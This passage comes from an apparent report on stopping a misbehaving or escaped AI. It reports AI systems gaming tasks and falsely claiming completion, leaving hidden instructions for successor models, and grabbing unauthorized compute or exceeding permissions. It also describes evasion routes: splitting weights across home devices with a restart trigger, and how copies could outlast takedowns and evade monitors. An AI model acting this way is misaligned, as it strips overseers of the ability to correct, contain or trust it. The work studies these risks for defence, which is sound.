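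Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, prefer a halt that governments agree on and prepare for in advance. Their papers from 2024 and 2025 describe what countries would need in order to stop dangerous AI work and check that others had stopped, including knowing where the chips are, inspecting data centers and monitoring what the chips do. Their draft treaty would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored sites.

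That limit is far below anything a government now tracks, and it would make a large hidden workforce of AI copies very difficult to assemble. But it would not cover an eight-chip H200 server, which can run a compressed version of Mistral Large 4. Preparing this way would take years of diplomacy, but it would remove much of the delay in an emergency, since officials would already know where the machines were and who had the authority to stop them.

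## Misbehaviour inside the developer's own facility

Even if a government could find and stop every machine, it would depend on step 7, the claim that switching off a model ends the harm. The hardest case for that claim is a model working for the company that built it. Such a model doesn't need to steal its weights or find chips, and its work goes straight into the company's code, research and next models. The developer can stop the model in minutes, but that doesn't remove the work it has already done.

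### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which measured most of them itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of Claude's code had become the slowest step in the company's work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

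In September, Anthropic published a measure of AI involvement in its research as well as its code, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and a person only supervises. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led under 1% of tasks in February and 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and worked with full autonomy in none of it.

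*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of the work AI did. Claude was therefore judging its own contribution, and could have overestimated or underestimated it.

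METR provided a partial outside check in November, after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive.

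The two figures can both be right. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't help with the rest, the whole would go about 1.9 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.9

But the 12 is an average of people's impressions, and the 1.9 depends on benchmarks that may not track every kind of progress. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up. The public couldn't use the models behind the gains. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR's report gives only their code names.

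### Stopping a process and reversing its effects

Sienicki and Sienicki analyze preventing a harmful process separately from recovering after one, and they warn that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. An AI developer has this problem because it would normally use its own models to find and repair damage that its models had done.

How much there is to repair depends on how long the misbehavior went unnoticed:

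work to recheck = output per day × days until discovery

Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家. At that rate, if the company had discovered a problem after 11 days, the time OpenAI took to get its alert in July, it would have had more than 350 million decisions to sort through. Most would be trivial and software could search them, but no team of people could read them all.

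Flawed safety research is the harm that requires the least planning by the AI. Developers use models to write tests, run experiments and analyze the results, and they rely on those results when they decide whether the next model is safe. An AI with no hostile aim could corrupt this work by making failed tasks look finished.

Current models often cheat or lie about their work when a task is very hard. 80,000 Hours describes a programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another model, told to make a program run faster, disabled the timer instead. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. Companies report much lower rates in ordinary work, but the rate in safety research is probably higher, because many of its questions are hard to answer and check.

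A shutdown would prevent new false results but wouldn't correct the old ones. The developer could rerun the experiments, and models have become good at this kind of work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. Rerunning an experiment would expose invented numbers but might not reveal that a test was too badly designed to find the problem. It also wouldn't undo a decision based on the result. A company can withdraw a closed model that it wrongly judged safe, but it can't recall weights it has published.

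A model could also make hidden changes to the next model or to software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an attempt to "poison its successor" as an example of a severe risk that can arise long before a company releases anything. A model that prepares training data or writes the code that scores answers could, in principle, cause the next model to learn behaviour its developers didn't choose.

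In the closest reported case, OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch. OpenAI's staff could read those written notes, but a tendency hidden in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

Switching off the first model would not fix a successor that it had already altered. The developer would have to delete the successor, go back to a saved version from before the tampering, and train again from there. This works only if the developer knows when the tampering began. It also sacrifices more progress as AI development speeds up. Three months of work at Anthropic's present pace is equivalent to almost six months at its pace a year earlier. A developer facing such a loss would be tempted to patch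 the successor instead, without knowing whether the patch had worked.

Ordinary software is easier to repair because developers record every change to their code and can reverse it. The company could clean its own systems within days of identifying the bad changes. Customers who had installed the software would still need to update it, and an attacker might already have used the flaw to get into their systems.

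Unauthorized use of the company's chips is the easiest of these harms to undo. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent might want extra computing power even if it had no larger ambitions, because developers reward models for completing tasks but limit the computing they may use. An agent that finds more has a better chance of success. In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5 through an account that had no credit left, so it searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that.

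Once the developer ends such an agent's processes, the chips are free again and the company has lost only some electricity and computing time. The lasting damage would come from what the agents did with the chips in the meantime, such as finding passwords, changing code or copying weights. A rogue deployment that made extra attempts at a benchmark for a week would matter little, but one that spent an hour sending the weights outside the company could do irreversible damage.

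Influence on staff is the hardest harm to measure. An AI can influence staff without persuading them if they come to depend on it. Someone who believes AI makes her 12 times as productive would expect to lose over 90% of her output if the company turned it off, so she has a motive to doubt warnings about the AI even if it never mentions them.

After a shutdown, an employee whom the AI had won over would still be on its side and still have her badge and passwords. One defense is to require several people's consent for the most dangerous actions. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, and that Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule as of May 2026. An AI would then need to persuade or deceive two people, though that might be easier if the whole team already relied on its advice.

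Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI doesn't in itself mean losing control, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. A developer could test whether it still has that ability by working without its newest model for a week.

### METR's test of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct study of whether AI agents could cause such trouble inside the companies that build them. The report, published in May, assesses the situation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write out as they work. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

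METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the company's safeguards). The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and a list of real incidents. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behavior, which are hard to interpret.

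METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as they could easily check their progress. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Anthropic's best internal models did about as well as chance at telling 16 effective plans for evading its oversight from 16 ineffective ones. In a test of business judgment reported by 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs.

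On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many real cases of harmful behavior but varied in quality and could be fooled.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep any deployment running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defenses from the inside for METR, estimated that a hostile Claude could act for a few days, or at most weeks, before someone caught it. In that time it might plant weaknesses to make later sabotage easier, but he expected the company to find and fix most of them.

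That supports step 7, provided the company investigates and treats the shutdown as urgent. OpenAI took days to notice the July attack on Hugging Face because nobody was actively investigating. A finding that a company would win the contest once it started looking is little evidence of how soon it would look.

The conclusion will also go out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and Anthropic alone has finished at least three more capable models since March. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. The November study of Anthropic was a separate project about the speed of AI research.

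The study's terms limited what METR could publish. Any company could have left without explanation before approving the use of its information, and the companies could remove or anonymize details. METR publicly disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were hard to defend fully and not very relevant, because it needed good relations with the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements.

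### What the developer can see and restore

Optimists can argue that if an AI is going to misbehave, its developer's own data center is the best place for that to happen. The developer has the agent's commands, its written reasoning and the code it changed, while an investigator tracking a copy of the AI on a rented server abroad might have only a few network records.

Anthropic already uses such records on a large scale. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about 0.002%. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to a person, according to IT之家.

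The agents' written reasoning makes these records more useful. METR found that the most advanced models relied on it for hard tasks and couldn't do long chains of reasoning without it, so an agent planning complicated sabotage would probably have to write down some of the plan. Companies mostly use their own models to read the records. Those models may be untrustworthy too, but companies can test them by giving them staged examples of misconduct and counting how many they report.

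The developer also has sole control of the hardware, so it can stop a model without a court order or the help of a utility or foreign government. If it finds that a model has gone wrong, it can return to a version saved earlier in training and have that version recheck the later one's work. It can do none of this with copies that have escaped.

The optimists' case is strong if the developer watches closely, investigates early and accepts what it loses by going back. OpenAI had the same advantages in July but didn't look at the right records in time. Running frontier models in large data centers gives the developer the means to protect itself and everyone else, but no one outside the company can make sure it uses them.

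The company has reasons not to go back to an earlier model. It would lose months of progress to competitors, and admitting why may frighten customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied its research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

California has taken OpenAI to court over this conflict of interest. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. If the number is even roughly right, the public had never heard of most of the incidents.

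Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because the company holds the records that would settle them. METR's November report on Anthropic shows how limited outside checks can be even when a company cooperates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that explaining what was speeding up the research would help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the company about its most important finding.

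### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

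The reason for putting evaluators inside the developer is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research, an outside tester of AI systems, points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether a company monitors all its agents or how it responds to a warning, which matter as much as the model does.

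Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It also says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

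In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe what those two groups will do. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.

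| Evaluator and company | Work | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
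| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, looks like contract work.

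METR's six-person team at Anthropic can examine only a small part of the company's work. If the team did nothing but read the 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week, it would have less than nine seconds for each one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up, and he wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. A small team can still do useful work by choosing a few serious incidents and following each from the first warning to the company's response.

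Money could also compromise the evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs.

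Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make it harder for evaluators to learn about problems that aren't in the records. Under the Apollo agreement, evaluators can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently.

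The restriction on Transluce matters most for step 7, because the models a developer uses only internally are often its newest, and they have the closest contact with its code and its next models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model, it could report the problem to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but couldn't publish the finding. OpenAI would still decide whether to switch the model off.

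## What internet shutdowns and botnet takedowns show

Suppose an AI has escaped from its developer's sites and has copies on several hundred servers in a dozen countries. Nobody has ever had to stop such a system. The closest precedents are government shutdowns of a whole country's internet and police takedowns of botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled by criminals.

### How a government cuts off a country

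The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers, the machines that direct traffic, use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighboring networks which addresses they can reach. If a provider withdraws its announcements, its customers' computers stay on, but data from elsewhere has no route to them.

A government can also leave the routes in place and order operators to discard the traffic. This works best where nearly all international connections pass through a few gateways that the state controls, and it lets officials exempt a list of users. For a local blackout, a mobile operator can turn off data service on particular towers while leaving phone calls on. Officials usually send orders to companies that need a government license to stay in business, rather than operating the equipment themselves.

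Egypt's government had internet providers withdraw their routes on January 28, 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Shortly after midnight, five large providers went offline within about 13 minutes. Renesys, which monitored internet routing, thought the short gaps between them looked like the result of a series of phone calls. About 90% of Egypt's routes disappeared. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Some Egyptians used old modems to dial providers in Europe.

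Iran's government has more experience with shutdowns. It cut the country off from the internet for almost seven days in November 2019 and for 48.5 hours in June 2025, according to Georgia Tech (2026). It did so again on January 8, 2026, to stop protesters from organizing, and restored partial access later that month. When the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, it imposed a blackout that lasted 88 days. Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* calls it the longest on record for any country except North Korea, which has never been widely connected to the internet.

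The January cut worked by discarding traffic. A graph that the nonprofit Internet Society (2026) reproduced shows that Iranian devices stopped answering test messages from IODA, a Georgia Tech project that measures outages, while the country's BGP routes stayed the same. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that responses dropped to 3%. Traffic fell by 90% within half an hour, according to *Iran's Internet Blackout by the Numbers* (2026).

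| | Egypt, 2011 | Iran, February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five large providers gone in about 13 minutes | Not measured here, but 90% of traffic gone in half an hour in January |
| Completeness | About 90% of routes at first, nearly all after Noor went down | Almost total for ordinary users |
| Duration | About 5.5 days | 88 days |
| Cost | About $18 million a day, $90 million in all (OECD) | $30 million to $40 million a day, so $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion in all |
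| What survived | Noor for three days, dial-up calls abroad, cables passing through the country | A domestic network, approved users, some satellite connections |

Iran could keep its blackout going 16 times as long as Egypt did, partly because it had built a national network that works without the global internet. Banking and local messaging apps kept running on it. Egypt had no such network and restored service within a week, although the protests had grown in the meantime. Mubarak resigned nine days after service returned.

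Restoring a country's internet access also takes time. On the evening that Iran's government lifted the blackout, connectivity was back to 86% of normal, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reported that traffic the next day was only about 40% of its old level.

A shutdown would cost a richer country much more. The OECD estimated that Egypt's shutdown cost it 3% to 4% of its daily economic output. The same share of the American economy, at about $30 trillion a year, would be $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion a day. The true figure is probably higher, because Americans now depend on the internet far more than Egyptians did in 2011.

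Partial shutdowns are common. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly report of the digital rights group Access Now, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Many covered only one region or blocked one platform. Outsiders imposed 18 of them, on people in seven countries and territories. Governments therefore have much more experience disrupting their own networks than other countries' networks, and stopping an AI spread over a dozen countries would require both.

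### What a blackout would do to an AI

Cutting a country off from the internet would do more to keep an AI from spreading than to stop the copies already there. A dial-up line running at 56 kilobits a second would need about four and a half years to carry a terabyte of weights out of the country, but only about nine seconds to carry a 10,000-word message. Copies already running in several countries could therefore coordinate over almost any connection that survived, though they couldn't send the model anywhere new.

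Satellite links can get around a border cut, but governments are getting better at blocking them. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 satellite internet shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024, and Iran blocked SpaceX's Starlink service in January 2026.

A bigger problem is that shutdowns exempt some networks. IPinfo (2026), a company that maps internet addresses, found that the Iranian networks that stayed connected belonged to state bodies, universities and certain commercial cloud providers. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes the system behind such exceptions as a two-tier whitelist. Governments protect these networks because their economies and security services need them, but the same networks also hold most of a country's AI chips. A blackout designed to silence people would therefore spare many of the servers that an AI would want to use.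 To contain an AI, officials would instead have to disconnect cloud companies and research computers while leaving home users online, which no country is known to have tried.

### How a botnet takedown works

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with the same malicious program, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer regularly contacts a control server for instructions. The operators may use the network to send spam or steal passwords, or rent it to gangs that lock companies' files and demand a ransom.

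Investigators start by infecting their own computers and recording which servers the malicious program contacts. Once they have mapped the control servers, they get court orders and seize them in several countries on the same day, so the operators can't move to any that remain. Many malicious programs find their control server through a domain name, like those people type to reach websites. The authorities can have the registry that manages the name point it at a "sinkhole", a server that defenders run. Infected computers then contact the sinkhole, and the defenders can record the computers' addresses and warn internet providers.

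Investigators who capture the operators' control system can also order the infected computers to delete the malware. Police arrest the operators when they can, but many live in Russia or other countries that won't extradite them.

| Botnet and date of action | Computers infected | Preparation | Who took part | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | 9 to 15 million, by early estimates | Weeks | Companies, researchers and registries for 110 domain suffixes | It never went away, and about a million computers still had it six years later |
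| Emotet, January 2021 | Over 1.6 million | About two years | Eight countries | Yes, after ten months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Over 700,000 | At least ten weeks of mapping | Seven countries | Small campaigns within four months |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | Over 300,000 | Some sealed charges dated from 2022 | Seven countries | Yes, after about six months |

The operators of the Conficker botnet adapted it while defenders were trying to stop it. Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows from November 2008. Each day the program calculated 250 new domain names and tried them all, so its operators needed to register only one to reach the infected computers. Microsoft, security researchers and internet registries formed a working group that registered the names first. Within weeks the operators released a version that generated 50,000 names a day and had each computer try 500 of them.

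The defenders had to block all 50,000 names every day. An operator who registered a single unblocked name could expect 1% of the infected computers to find it within a day, and those computers could pass the new instructions directly to others. It took the working group about three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and it largely kept the operators from using the network. It couldn't clean the computers, because that required millions of owners to install an update. In April 2009, some machines still received new software from one another.

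The police had more success with Emotet, which criminals used to deliver other malicious software. In January 2021, authorities in Europe and North America took over several hundred control servers. German police then sent the infected computers an update that deleted Emotet on April 25. That November, the operators used a different botnet, TrickBot, to install Emotet on new machines. Microsoft and the US military had tried to disable TrickBot in autumn 2020 but only partly succeeded.

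The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and told the infected computers to download an uninstaller. The operation included no arrests, and Microsoft saw new emails spreading an updated version that December, but Qakbot has never returned to its old size. In 2025, American prosecutors charged the network's alleged leader, a Russian, and accused him of continuing to attack companies by other means.

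DanaBot, a program for stealing passwords and money, was one target of Operation Endgame, a series of police actions that Europol coordinates. In one week of May 2025, the authorities took down about 300 servers and 650 domains belonging to several criminal networks, and the United States charged 16 people over DanaBot. The security company Zscaler found a new version of DanaBot in use that November.

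These four aren't a representative sample, and some networks never recover. Gameover Zeus, a botnet that infected up to a million computers, stayed small after an international operation in 2014. But when the people who built a network remained free and kept their code, they could usually start again.

That problem would be worse with an AI, because the AI would be both the program and the operator. Police could arrest people who helped it, but that would not remove the skill needed to rebuild. The removal command might not work either. Infected computers accept an uninstaller because the malicious program carries out any order that arrives through the right channel, whereas an agent told to delete itself may decide that the message is fake. Investigators who controlled a message board like the one the Hugging Face attackers used could still read the agents' messages and perhaps post misleading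 instructions.

The preparation times are just as discouraging. Police could spend two years mapping Emotet because the damage it did in the meantime was large but bearable. If an AI were doing permanent harm, the mapping alone could take longer than the time available to stop it.

### Three worldwide options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a scenario in which an AI has already spread around the world and threatens humanity's survival. He looks only at methods that could work worldwide and that the United States could use alone and at short notice. This excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, and leaves three options.

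The most drastic is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead in space or the upper atmosphere. The pulse induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, even a one-centimeter conductor picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components.

But the area that a single explosion covers at high strength is only about 100,000 square kilometers, a little larger than Portugal. The number of warheads needed is therefore

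warheads = area to cover ÷ 100,000 km²

Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. By the same formula, covering all of it would take 1,500, nearly as many warheads as the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. The explosions would also have to happen one at a time, with gaps of unknown length, because each one temporarily changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next.

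Even then, the pulse might not disable the AI. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field to a tenth, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid, with its long exposed lines, would probably suffer more damage than the chips. That would hurt an AI that relied on the grid, but it would also hurt the people fighting it. The pulse would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and nothing in his analysis suggests it would work better than attacking specific sites once someone had located them.

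His second option is to shut down the internet worldwide. He describes three ways to attempt it.

Egypt's officials had to order only a handful of companies, all subject to Egyptian law, to withdraw their internet routes. Doing the same worldwide would require control of nearly all the "Tier 1" companies, which run the internet's international backbone. Most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and other networks' monitoring systems might automatically undo the change.

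The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers at the top of that system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all of them shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, once the copies stored elsewhere had expired. People would be unable to reach most sites, but an AI could keep a list of numerical addresses and connect without using names. Conficker was easier to fight because it needed domain names to get its orders.

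The last way is to disconnect the equipment physically. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers a complete cut physically impossible on any useful timescale, since traffic could still travel over satellites and companies' private links.

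All three methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, and Vermeer points out that they would have to organize this without the internet.

The third option is to send specialized AI tools after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter would have a big advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI relied on stolen machines. But to beat a capable opponent, it might need as much freedom to act as the rogue AI has, which would make it dangerous too.

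The Welchia worm, released in August 2003, is a small precedent for spreading one program to remove another. It broke into Windows computers through the same flaw as a destructive worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But its searches for more computers flooded networks with traffic, disrupting Air Canada's check-in systems and a US Navy network. Welchia was a simple program, and its author apparently meant well but couldn't control the side effects. The uninstallers that police sent to the Emotet and Qakbot botnets caused far less trouble because they went only to computers that were already infected and didn't spread by themselves.

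Vermeer finds the tools somewhat more promising than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. He suggests combining the options, for example by sending hunters first and then restricting the internet to keep the AI from spreading again. The hunters would have to go first because they also need a network to reach their targets.

Vermeer's overall finding, that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, follows partly from his focus on the American government acting alone and without notice. Under those limits, it has few good options for almost any worldwide problem. Vermeer accepts this, and argues that countries that had planned together beforehand could take quick local and national measures instead. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly recommends that AI developers prepare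 fast, flexible containment measures and that governments coordinate across borders.

### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

Emotet's return shows why stopping a system temporarily isn't enough. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds a plan around the distinction between containment, which keeps an AI from operating freely, and "threat neutralization," which removes it. If officials lift containment before removing the AI, it can operate freely again.

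Containment targets the data centers, networks, power, factories and robots that an AI needs to survive. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much disruption they would cause. Class 0 measures are limited to a single facility. Class 1 measures shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 measures shut down essential infrastructure, such as electricity, across wide areas and could endanger billions of people. He expects a big jump in disruption from Class 0 to Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread well beyond two or three.

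He also separates accidents from attacks. If many AI systems react to one another too quickly for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them all, and operators can restart them after a check. If an AI is deliberately resisting control, each measure should stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because the AI could wait out a breaker that resets itself.

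His rule for choosing a class is that the measure should do about as much damage as the incident. At the earlier estimate of roughly $3 billion a day, a 30-day American internet shutdown would cost $90 billion, so the rule would allow it only against an AI that seemed likely to do at least that much harm. The rule is sensible, but officials would have to predict what the AI would do next. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, though he concedes that both are crucial, and people failed at both in the 2026 incidents.

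In Gruetzemacher's most worrying example, an AI evades neutralization by splitting its weights among many home devices before officials contain it. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. He admits that the revived AI might run very slowly.

Storing the pieces would be much easier than running them. Suppose the 610 GB file for Mistral Large 4 is cut into 610 pieces of one gigabyte, and k devices hold each piece. If defenders clean a share c of all the devices at random, the chance that every piece survives somewhere is

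(1 − cᵏ)⁶¹⁰

With 20 devices per piece, or about 12,000 in all, the file would almost certainly survive a cleanup of half the devices but would almost certainly be lost if defenders cleaned 90% of them. For the file to have a 95% chance of surviving a 90% cleanup, the AI would need about 90 devices per piece, or 55,000 in all, less than a fifth of the number that DanaBot infected. Better encoding would lower these numbers. Defenders against Conficker never got close to a 90% cleanup in the first year.

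But a scattered file can't do anything until someone gathers it on suitable hardware. The AI would need a server with several large accelerators, or a slow chain of home computers, while people were watching for exactly that. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest protection would be to keep networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts that any society would accept either unless the damage had been nearly fatal.

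### Why a large model is easier to find than a botnet

Almost any computer can be part of a botnet, but most can't run a large AI model. METR's threshold for a serious rogue AI population is 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers, while the Emotet botnet infected more than 1.6 million computers. People fighting the Conficker worm had to persuade millions of people to update their home computers. The AI servers would mostly belong to cloud companies, universities and businesses with paid technical staff, so a few hundred phone calls might reach most of the owners.

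The chips alone would also draw about 7 megawatts, assuming 5.6 kilowatts per server. If that load were spread over a dozen countries, it would be too small to detect on any electricity grid. But the owners of such expensive machines would have far more reason to investigate than the owner of an infected laptop, who may never notice the infection.

This advantage is smaller for smaller models. Gamers own millions of graphics cards that can run a small model, so a population of small models would be much more like a botnet and almost as hard for police to clear. The copies would be weaker than frontier models, but the Emotet botnet did a lot of damage without any intelligence.

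Missed copies matter more than they do with ordinary criminals. Suppose the authorities raid all the servers they know of on the same day and stop 95% of the copies. If the survivors could double their number every d days, the population would be back to its old size after

d × log₂(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 4.3 × d days

The population would recover in about a month if it doubled every week, and in four or five days if it doubled every day. Emotet's operators took ten months to rebuild. Nobody knows how fast a real population would double. It could easily be slow, since the survivors would have to find more of the same scarce servers after their owners had been warned. That search would probably limit growth more than copying would, because Palisade Research's agents made each copy in an hour or less.

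The surviving copies would also know how the authorities had found the others. Conficker's operators needed a few weeks to write a version that got around the defenders' method. An AI with good programming skills might do this in hours, and so during the takedown itself if that lasted several days. Timing would therefore matter even more than it does against criminals. Police already try to act in every country at once, but the 2021 operation against Emotet involved only eight countries, all on reasonably good terms. A rogue AI would benefit from putting some of its copies in countries that don't cooperate with one another.

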